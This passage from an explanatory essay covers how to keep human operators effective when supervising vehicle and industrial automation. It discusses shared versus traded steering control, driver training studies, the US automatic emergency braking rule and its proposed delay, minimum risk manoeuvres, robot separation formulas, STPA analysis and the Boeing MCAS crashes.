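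That is one driver on one evening, but the new Tesla drivers Mueller and colleagues observed also learned how long they could delay responding to alerts. The alerts may still have helped in both cases, since the drivers might have looked away for longer without them.

A fair test would apply a stricter rule in randomly chosen cars and compare how often and for how long their drivers looked away with the same figures for other cars. Carmakers could already collect much of this data. Ford receives a short record from a random sample of its cars whenever the monitoring system issues an alert. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require that crash recorders store driver alerts. These records would help investigators, but they would not show how drivers respond on the many trips that end safely.

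Stricter rules would help less with drivers who are watching the road but waiting for the car to act. The drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track were looking at the object they hit. A camera can measure where a driver is looking much more easily than it can detect whether the driver expects to have to brake.

### Sharing the wheel or trading it

One way to keep drivers ready to act is to keep them steering. In haptic shared control, a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the path the machine has chosen. The driver feels the force and can follow or resist it, and the angle of the steering wheel still determines the angle of the front wheels. In traded control, which includes most partial automation today, the machine steers until the driver takes over. A car can also combine the two, for example by sharing the steering while adaptive cruise control handles the speed.

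De Winter and colleagues debated haptic shared control and traded control in their lectures for ten years before publishing the arguments. Their paper begins with six pitfalls of automation: loss of awareness of the situation or of the machine's mode, loss of skill, workload that is too low or too high, riskier behaviour, misuse and disuse. One author then argues that haptic shared control may remedy these problems, and another replies that traded control is the more promising way to make roads safer.

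The case for sharing the steering is that a driver who steers all the time keeps practising and can feel an error through the wheel as it begins. Abbink argued in earlier work that the aim is to keep the person involved enough to catch the machine's errors when it suddenly reaches its limits, not to steer better than a person alone.

However, De Winter and a colleague had concluded in 2011 that shared control performed only slightly better than manual driving. Shared control also gives drivers little of the rest that many want from automation, because they have to keep steering. Automatic emergency braking, which has the best crash record of any of these systems, is a form of traded control because the machine takes over the brakes completely, without needing the driver's agreement.

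Much of the disagreement depends on how often the machine needs correcting. The authors agree that traded control works better in simple environments and shared control in moderately complex ones. This makes sense if the machine rarely fails on an empty motorway, where constant steering would waste effort, but makes more mistakes among parked cars and cyclists. However, a motorway can stop being simple in a few seconds. Interstate 10 was nearly empty when the San Antonio driver reached the stopped Honda, and a rule based on the type of road would have left him with traded control.

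Few researchers have tested the two designs side by side. George, Suryana and colleagues, including Abbink, did so with 24 drivers in a simulator in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026). Wearing virtual reality headsets, participants overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming cars. The speed was fixed at 50 km/h, so the drivers could only steer. Each person drove four times with each design, and on every drive the machine steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider.

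With shared control, drivers responded sooner by 1.33 standard deviations, a large difference. Their minimum time to collision was also longer, but only by 0.35 standard deviations, and their peak force was lower. There was no significant difference in how smoothly the car moved or how strongly driver and machine pulled against each other.

The gap between the two main results matters because safety depends more on the margin to the motorcyclist than on the reaction time. The researchers also had to define a reaction differently for each design. With shared control, they measured the time until driver and machine began to push in opposite directions, and with traded control, the time until the driver gained control of the steering. These definitions may explain part of the large difference in reaction times.

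The machine failed on every drive, and the researchers had told participants that it might, so the experiment can't show whether shared control would keep people alert through months without a failure. The traded version also gave no warnings or takeover requests. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method, not as general findings about the two designs.

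Drivers' impressions would be a poor way to choose between these designs. In the experiment, people who reacted later tended to report more control over the car. The researchers suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like being in control than an early, small one. Some participants also disliked being pushed in a direction they had not chosen, and one felt less responsible as a result. A stronger motor makes the guidance easier to feel but harder to override.

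### Teaching drivers what the car can't do

Training costs less than new hardware, but it has to change what drivers do as well as what they know. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) read the manuals of 12 carmakers and found that the same functions had different names and different minimum speeds for switching them on. They then compared three kinds of training in a study of 36 middle-aged and older people who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping assistance.

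Twelve people read extracts from owner's manuals, and twelve read an illustrated summary on a tablet. The other twelve practised in a simulator with eight situations that the systems handle badly, including a stationary vehicle, fog and a lane closed with cones. Each person trained for 30 minutes. Within a week, everyone drove a real car for about 37 minutes, mostly on motorways, with an experimenter on board.

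All three groups learned a lot. Among people who read the manuals, scores on true-or-false questions rose by 28 percentage points and were still up by 25 after the drive. On multiple-choice questions, they rose by 49 points and were still up by 46. The summary added 18 points to the multiple-choice gain at first, but its advantage was no longer statistically significant after the drive. Simulator practice did no better than the manuals, and its immediate gain on true-or-false questions was 17 points smaller. Since each group had only 12 people, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

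During the drive, people who had read the summary switched on lane keeping assistance 1.40 times as often as those who had read the manuals, and adaptive cruise control 1.45 times as often. The researchers interpret this as safer use, but drivers may switch a system on more often because they choose their moments well, are curious, or find that it keeps switching off. The researchers staged no failures, so the drive did not test whether anyone would take over in time. The study also had no untrained group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from answering the questions more than once.

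They also cite reasons for caution about training. In a 2019 study by Noble and colleagues, training with manuals or multimedia hardly changed how people drove. Beggiato and colleagues found in 2015 that drivers tended to forget limits of adaptive cruise control that they had not experienced. Such forgetting is a serious problem when drivers rarely meet a limit, such as the one Ford's system has with stationary vehicles. In 2024, Singer and colleagues found that training that emphasised a system's capabilities made people overconfident, even though the information was accurate.

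### Practising the takeover

In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training drivers to take over from the automation. The 48 participants had held a licence for less than a year. One group learned only how to operate the system. Another also had lessons on the system's limits, distraction and drivers' legal responsibility. A third had these lessons and then practised the steps of a takeover four times, with feedback after each attempt.

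In the test, drivers did sums or a memory task on a screen while a simulated Level 3 car drove itself. The car gave them 6 or 10 seconds to take over before it reached roadworks or dense fog. Both groups that had the lessons took over about 0.8 seconds sooner than the group that did not. At 120 km/h, the road's speed limit, a car travels 27 metres in that time. Practice did not make drivers take over any sooner, but those who had practised stayed about 11 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than the untrained group.

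Where drivers looked before the request may explain much of this result. The car was at Level 3, so they were allowed to look away from the road, but people who had the lessons spent about 15 percentage points less time looking at the task screen than the untrained group, and those who had also practised spent about 23 points less. The practice group also completed fewer sums. They may have taken over sooner because they were already watching the road, rather than because they were better at taking over. If so, the training improves safety by getting drivers to give up some of the free time that makes a Level 3 car attractive. The test also came directly after the training, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts.

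What training emphasizes may also matter. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by DeGuzman and Donmez in which people took over sooner after training about their responsibilities than after training about the system's limits. Training about limits also made people less interested in using such systems. But telling drivers that they must intervene is not always enough, since the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track had been told this too.

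Airlines had a similar problem when automation made cockpits more complicated, and longer manuals did not solve it. They began to teach pilots about their own attention and their new role as well as the equipment. The pilot not at the controls became the "pilot monitoring", with active duties.

A course for drivers could cover the same topics. Drivers would learn, for example, that when the car ahead swerves, adaptive cruise control needs time to detect what is now in front of it, and that they probably overestimate how fast they can take over. They would also learn to leave the automation off when drowsy, since having less to do makes it harder to stay alert. Drivers could decide on such rules before setting off, when they have time to think.

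Training is harder to deliver to drivers than to pilots, because people borrow and rent cars and nobody checks what they know. Some governments have started to involve carmakers. According to Wang and colleagues, China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2025 that require carmakers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems.

### Handing the task back

Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift to preserve skill. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment that gives some idea of how much practice a person might need. People learned to keep a model aircraft level and pointing straight ahead, then stopped for one or two years. When they returned, they did worse in the first 15 minutes than at the end of their training. De Winter and colleagues also cite research that found people forget the steps of a procedure more readily than this kind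 of continuous control. A practice schedule should therefore include procedures and diagnosis as well as steering or hand-flying.

The studies of airline pilots also support regular practice, since recent hand-flying predicted accuracy better than total experience did. But the studies did not randomly assign pilots to practise more or less. A convincing test would do so, giving some crews extra manual approaches for a year and comparing their skills with other crews' before and afterwards.

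In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested whether a spell of manual work improves operators' attention, using a flight simulation like the ones in the earlier complacency studies. In one group, the computer handed the gauge-watching task back to each person for ten minutes at a fixed time. In another, it did so only if the person had been monitoring poorly. When the computer resumed the task, both groups caught significantly more of its failures than they had before. Since the fixed schedule also worked, operators may benefit from manual work even if the machine can't measure their attention. But the sessions were short and the failures frequent, so the result may not carry over to a car that fails once a year.

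Manual practice adds risk if people have more accidents by hand than with automation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver has 4 crashes per million miles by hand and 2 with automation. If the driver does 10% of the miles by hand for practice, the overall rate rises to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2. To offset this, practice would have to reduce the crash rate with automation by about 11%, to 1.78. Practising in a simulator or on easy roads would reduce the added risk, but might also teach less.

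Adaptive automation is meant to shift work between the system and the operator at suitable times. De Winter and colleagues list several possible triggers for these shifts, including the stage of the task, the vehicle's location and signals from the operator's body. For example, a system could take on more work when a pilot is overloaded and give some back when the pilot is bored.

A car that returned control to the driver on detecting distraction would do so when the driver was least ready for it. The car would need to act before attention had fallen far, and leave enough time for a takeover. Each automatic change also gives the operator one more thing to keep track of. De Winter and colleagues note that people are more likely to misjudge which mode a machine is in when it has many modes and can switch between them by itself.

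### Showing how confident the machine is

A display of the machine's confidence could show drivers when to pay closer attention. If the lane markings fade, for instance, a bar on the dashboard might drop from high to low before the steering fails. This should help drivers match their trust more precisely to what the machine can do, which Lee and See call better resolution.

In 2013, Helldin and colleagues used a driving simulator to test a display that showed how certain the automation was. Drivers who had the display took control faster when they needed to, although they spent less time looking at the road. Wang and colleagues cite more recent work by Lee and Pitts, who found that showing the car's confidence in detecting obstacles can make handovers safer.

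These displays help only if the machine's confidence falls when it is about to fail. Confidence can fall when a lane marking is blurred, because the car's software is searching for lane markings. But it may stay high if the sensors miss a vehicle stopped in the road. A display would not have helped in the Philadelphia crash either, because the car detected the stopped Elantra too late for the driver to react.

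Drivers may also come to watch the display instead of the road. The drivers in Helldin's study could safely look away from the road because the display was informative. If it missed one failure in a hundred, drivers who relied on it would have trouble noticing that failure.

### High automation and high human control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that good design can achieve high levels of both human control and automation. He treats the two as separate axes and objects to scales like SAE's, which run in a single line from human control to full automation. Most of the proposals above assume instead that a more capable machine leaves people with less control, so designers have to restore some of it.

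Shneiderman gives digital cameras as one example. The camera sets the focus and exposure and steadies the image, while the photographer views the result on the screen, decides when to shoot and can refocus by touching a different point. Another example is a device that lets hospital patients request pain medication by squeezing a trigger. In the version Shneiderman recommends, sensors and software help choose a suitable dose and prevent an overdose, and staff in a control centre watch for faults across hundreds of devices.

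He accepts low human control for airbags and anti-lock brakes, which have to act faster than a person can. He also warns against excessive automation, such as MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, and excessive human control, which allows people to make deadly mistakes. In his view, the self-driving cars of 2020 had plenty of automation but too little human control, and cars could have high levels of both by 2040.

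His examples show that the two can coexist when control means telling a machine what to do. The photographer can see a mistake immediately and take another picture. For a driver supervising partial automation, control means noticing a rare error and correcting it within seconds. A clear display and an easy override help, but the driver still has to be watching when the error occurs, and people are bad at keeping watch. Even the hospital control centre depends on someone noticing a fault among hundreds of devices that are working normally.

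Shneiderman acknowledges that questions remain, including the loss of skills that people need when automation fails and the difficulty of staying vigilant with little to do. He also calls for objective measures of control and autonomy. Until researchers have them, it is hard to test whether a particular car gives the driver a high level of control or only a steering wheel that the driver is free to use.

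## Designs that do not depend on the operator reacting in time

Even a trained and closely monitored driver will sometimes be looking away when the machine fails. Engineers can try to make such failures survivable without the driver's help. They usually do this by adding a second machine that takes over when the first fails, or by keeping the first out of situations where a person would have to take over.

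### The machine as the backup

Crash avoidance systems reverse the roles of partial automation. The person drives, and so has a reason to watch the road, while the machine monitors for rare emergencies, a task that would bore a person. As a hypothetical example, suppose a driver mishandles one hazard in 1,000 and emergency braking prevents half of the resulting crashes. Then one hazard in 2,000 ends in a crash, without the driver having to learn anything new.

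The benefit is smaller if the machine tends to miss the same hazards as the person, for example in the dark. This is a particular problem when emergency braking backs up partial automation, because both systems use the car's forward sensors. If the cruise control has failed to recognise a stopped car, emergency braking is probably less likely than usual to recognise it. Emergency braking that prevents half of an ordinary driver's crashes might prevent only a tenth of the crashes that partial automation fails to avoid. In the Ford cars that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia, engineers had also made both systems less responsive to stationary objects to reduce the risk of false alarms.

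### When the brakes come on

Emergency braking software estimates the time to collision by dividing the gap to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed. The car typically warns the driver when this time falls below one threshold and brakes when it falls below a lower one.

To avoid a stopped vehicle, a car approaching at speed *c* and braking at a constant deceleration *a* has to start when the time to collision is at least

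*c* / (2*a*).

To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car braking at 7 m/s² has to start braking about 9 metres away at 25 mph and about 55 metres away at 62 mph. That is 0.8 and 2.0 seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle. At the higher speed, the sensors therefore have to recognise the obstacle from six times as far away.

The software also has to allow for drivers who are about to steer. The time needed to steer around an obstacle depends little on speed. Moving two metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds. At 25 mph, a driver who has not turned the wheel by the time the brakes must come on can no longer steer clear, so braking does not interrupt a manoeuvre that would have worked. At 62 mph, the brakes must come on more than a second before the last chance to steer, so some drivers who were about to change lanes would feel the car brake for no apparent reason.

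### The US rule for emergency braking

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* states that the rule is meant for crashes in which drivers brake too weakly or not at all. By the end of 2023, 20 carmakers had already fitted such systems to at least 95% of their vehicles, so the rule matters mostly because it sets how well the systems must work.

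A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, even a stationary one, at up to 62 mph. It must also brake for vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to about 45 mph, and detect pedestrians both day and night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the rule does not specify how much the car must slow down, so a system that braked an instant before impact would comply.

A car that passes the 62 mph test should also crash less severely at higher speeds. The NTSB calculated that a car braking at 1 g, which is possible on a dry road, must start braking 146 feet before an obstacle to stop from 62 mph. If the San Antonio car had started braking at that distance from 74 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. The NTSB cites a study in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. But the NTSB calls the benefit speculative, and a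 system that recognises a stopped car in time at 62 mph may not do so at 74 mph.

Carmakers have opposed the rule from the start. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the industry's trade group asked NHTSA to reconsider, obtained only small changes, and sued in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule. The group says that stopping from 62 mph is practically impossible with available technology, and that the rule would make cars brake erratically.

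On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. Its press release is headlined *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, as if the change were final, but the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change. NHTSA says that in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for evidence on false braking.

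Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that calls the proposed two-year delay to the automatic emergency braking rule unnecessary and dangerous. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. If carmakers made no improvements until the rule required them, the delay would eventually lead to about 720 additional deaths. The actual number is probably lower because many models will improve anyway, and it would be lower still if the extra time prevented crashes caused by false braking.

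The same agency had estimated that the rule would cost $354 million a year and bring net benefits of $5.82 to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes, according to the Reuters story *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* on Boursorama. Because the estimated net benefits are so large, cost is a weaker argument for delay than doubt about whether cars can pass the test.

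### Keeping the backup on and the speed down

Drivers of the Ford model could switch off emergency braking for the rest of a trip and still use BlueCruise. The NTSB objects that this removes a layer of protection just when the driver may be paying less attention. It asked Ford to let BlueCruise run only when emergency braking is on. The federal standard would largely fix this problem in new cars, because it bars all but police vehicles from having a switch whose only purpose is to turn off emergency braking.

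The crashes give more support to the argument about speed, since neither driver had switched the braking off. At its loosest setting, Ford's speed limiting feature allows 65 mph in a 45 mph zone. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car at 65 mph needs about twice the braking distance it needs at 45 mph. Ford leaves drivers to judge whether the higher speed is safe, but to do so they would need to know how darkness and speed affect the car's ability to recognise a stationary vehicle. The NTSB does not consider relying on drivers' judgment in this way an effective safety strategy.

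If the driver accelerates past 80 mph, the limit for hands-free BlueCruise, the car keeps the automation on but switches to the mode that requires hands on the wheel. That mode works up to 113 mph, 23 mph above the highest speed at which the federal rule would require emergency braking to act.

In letters dated April 2026, the NTSB asked Ford for speed tolerances that take account of traffic, the road and the system's abilities, and asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on maximum speeds for partial automation in general. But a strict limit could lead a driver who wants to go 75 mph where the automation allows 60 to switch it off and drive at 75 by hand. Neither crash shows which is safer.

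### Restricting where the automation works

Carmakers can also limit a system to certain roads, which engineers call geofencing. Ford allows hands-free driving only on mapped motorways with wide enough lanes and gentle enough curves. After the 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to build in such restrictions instead of relying on the owner's manual. Ford did not sell partial automation at the time, and the NTSB now credits it with having these restrictions. But Ford's hands-on mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings, including some that may be too difficult for it.

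To enforce a restriction, the car has to locate itself on a map, check current conditions with its sensors, and keep the system off if either the location or the conditions are unsuitable. Maps can be out of date, as at the crash site in Philadelphia, where the Ford's map gave a limit of 55 mph but the roadwork signs set a limit of 45. Ford's speed feature gives priority to signs that the camera reads, but it was evidently off, because the car was going faster than the feature's loosest setting would have allowed. The roadworks didn't disable BlueCruise, although closed or narrowed lanes usually do.

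Conditions can also become unsuitable while the automation is on. If the car encounters fog or a closed lane, it has to return control to the driver or keep driving itself until it can stop. A geofence therefore reduces the number of difficult situations but can't eliminate takeovers.

Restrictions work best when they match the machine's limitations. A limit based on how poorly Ford's cruise control handles stationary vehicles would cap hands-free driving at 65 mph instead of 80, which many customers would find too slow for an American motorway. Even below 65 mph, the car slows only if its sensors recognise the obstacle.

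### Stopping when nobody takes over

A Level 3 car needs a plan for when the driver doesn't respond to its request to take over. UN Regulation 157 (2020) sets out such a plan for cars that keep their lane by themselves. It allows them to do so only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h.

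The car keeps driving after it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the prompt must become more insistent within four seconds. No sooner than ten seconds after the first prompt, the car may begin what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, turning on the hazard lights and slowing to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can take over at any point. When the need for a driver is predictable, for example because the motorway is about to end, the prompt must come early enough for the car to stop before that point. After a severe fault, the car may start to stop at once. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

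| Speed when the car asks | Distance in 10 seconds | Distance while stopping at 4 m/s² | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 14 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 19 s |

In most takeover experiments, a driver who needed 15 seconds to take over would have crashed. Under this sequence, the car would be slowing down by then with its hazard lights on. But the sequence begins only if the car detects a problem, so it does not help with silent failures, such as when the sensors never recognise a stopped vehicle.

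Stopping also creates a new hazard. A car that simply brakes in its lane would end up stationary in a live motorway lane, as the Honda in San Antonio and the two cars in Philadelphia did. Drivers behind it would then have to react in time, even though its own driver no longer does. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane, the car stands there for ten minutes, and one approaching driver in 10,000 fails to avoid it. About 167 drivers would approach the car, and the chance that at least one would hit it is about 1 in 60.

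A hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop than a traffic lane, but getting there requires the car to change lanes safely while something is already wrong. Pulling over can be much more dangerous than staying put, as it was in a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software had misread the crash as a side impact, so the taxi then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

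Stopping can cause trouble even where traffic is slow. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo taxis stood still at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for confirmation to remote staff, and that so many requests arrived at once that the replies were late. Although each car had stopped safely, together they added to the congestion.

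### Keeping a robot away from people

A factory robot can usually stop without endangering anyone, since there is no traffic behind it. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, whose current edition dates from 2025, makes use of this in a method called speed-and-separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance between worker and robot, and the robot slows or stops before the worker can reach it. The minimum distance is

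human speed × (robot's reaction time + stopping time) + robot speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + margins.

Suppose a worker walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the worker at 1.0 m/s. The sensors and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. The margins, which allow for measurement errors and an outstretched arm, are 0.2 metres in this example. The distance is

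1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres.

The reaction time in this formula is the robot's, so the robot will stop in time even if the worker is looking the other way.

A robot that slows down as people approach can let them come closer. At 0.5 m/s and with the same braking, it stops in 0.2 seconds and 0.05 metres, and the minimum distance falls to about 0.8 metres. Slower sensors increase the distance, to 2.3 metres if the reaction time at full speed is 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1. The calculation fails if a worker runs, or steps out from behind a machine blocking the sensor's view.

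Some jobs require people to touch the robot or work right next to it. For these, the standard allows designers to limit the force of contact instead of preventing it. One simple model treats the body as a spring of stiffness *k*. If *F* is the largest force allowed and *μ* combines the masses of the robot and the body part, the robot's speed must not exceed

*F* / √(*kμ*), where *μ* = (body mass × robot mass) / (body mass + robot mass).

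As an illustration, if the force limit for a brief blow to the chest is 280 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, the body mass is 40 kg and the robot arm has 10 kg of moving parts, then *μ* is 8 kg and the robot may move at about 0.6 m/s. With 40 kg of moving parts, the speed limit falls to 0.4 m/s. Limiting force therefore suits light, slow robots, while a robot that keeps its distance from people can be heavy and fast when nobody is near. Limiting force does not help if the robot is holding a blade, because even a gentle push can cut.

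### Analysing the operator as part of the system

Engineers have to anticipate a failure before they can design for an operator missing it. A traditional analysis looks for parts that might break, so it would have found little in the Ford crashes, where the equipment mostly worked as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents of this kind. It treats an accident as a loss of control, and both people and software as controllers.

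The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. For partial automation, one loss is a death, and one hazard is the car getting too close to a vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it. They then draw a diagram showing what each person or component controls and what information they get back. For example, the driver controls the brakes and the automation, and gets information from the road, the dashboard and the feel of the car. The analysts then consider four ways each control action could be unsafe.

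| How braking by the driver could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The driver doesn't brake when needed | The car is not slowing for a stopped vehicle, and neither is the driver |
| The driver brakes when it is harmful | Hard braking on a clear road with a lorry close behind |
| The driver brakes at the wrong time | Braking starts one second before impact |
| The driver stops braking too soon or too late | The driver lets go of the pedal, expecting the automation to finish the stop, but pressing the pedal has switched it off |

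For the first row, an analyst using STPA would ask why the driver's action made sense at the time, or why a safe one was impossible, because "driver error" would end the analysis too early. Perhaps the driver has not seen the vehicle, because the alert timer allows a long series of glances at a screen. Perhaps the driver has seen it but expects the car to brake, as most of those who crashed on Volvo's test track did. The driver can keep expecting this because the car has always braked before and nothing on the dashboard shows that it has not detected this vehicle. Or perhaps the driver understands the danger but is going too fast to stop.

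Each explanation leads to a requirement. The monitoring system must add up short glances, and the display must show which vehicles the car is responding to. The third requirement could be that the automation must drive slowly enough that the car can be expected to stop for an obstacle in its lane. Meeting this requirement would also address the first two explanations, since the car would no longer need the driver to brake.

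The diagram can include the manufacturer, which controls the design and needs information about how it performs. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an internet forum, so an analyst would mark that feedback as missing. STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so a team that can't fix everything still needs crash data or experiments to decide what to fix first. The analysis also covers only the scenarios that someone on the team imagines.

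### False alarms, bolder drivers and faulty protection

False alarms are the main drawback of a machine that acts without waiting for a person. If a car passed 100 signs, bridges and parked vehicles per mile (an invented figure), it would pass 1.2 million in a year of 12,000 miles. If its software mistook one in a million for an imminent collision, it would brake unnecessarily about once a year, probably more often than it prevented a crash. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the agency has been investigating false braking in certain Freightliner lorries since 2023, after 18 complaints. Some of the lorries stopped completely in the travel lane. The complaints show that false braking happens, but not how often.

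The US rule includes tests for false braking, in which a car drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars. Many other scenes can cause false braking. Lorry drivers have reported automatic braking for the shadow of an overpass and for a guardrail on a curve. Stricter requirements for stopping at high speed will make such errors harder to avoid, because the software will have to decide to brake when a possible obstacle is further away.

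People may also take more risks when they feel protected. In the 1980s, researchers in Munich compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer. The taxis with anti-lock brakes did not have fewer accidents, and observers who rode along found that their drivers braked and cornered more sharply. Emergency braking probably encourages less risk-taking, because drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working on any slippery road but may never feel emergency braking. Crash statistics still show a benefit from emergency braking, even if drivers do adapt to it.

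A protective system can also cause an accident. Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled near a stall. The first design needed two kinds of signal to activate and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, dropped one of the signals and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. This left MCAS relying on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the airflow, although the aircraft had two. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

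In STPA's terms, MCAS gave a command when it was harmful, and analysts should consider what would happen after such a command. Boeing did so but assumed that the pilots would respond within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. The airline pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. Pilots therefore had to correct the errors of a system meant to guard against pilot error, with less time and information than people who supervise ordinary automation have.

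Boeing's redesign no longer relies on such a quick response. The software compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree, it acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column. Emergency braking in cars has some of the same safeguards, since it usually combines camera and radar and acts only briefly. But comparing sensors can also keep a system from acting when it should. The Ford in Philadelphia probably did nothing because its camera did not confirm what the radar had detected.
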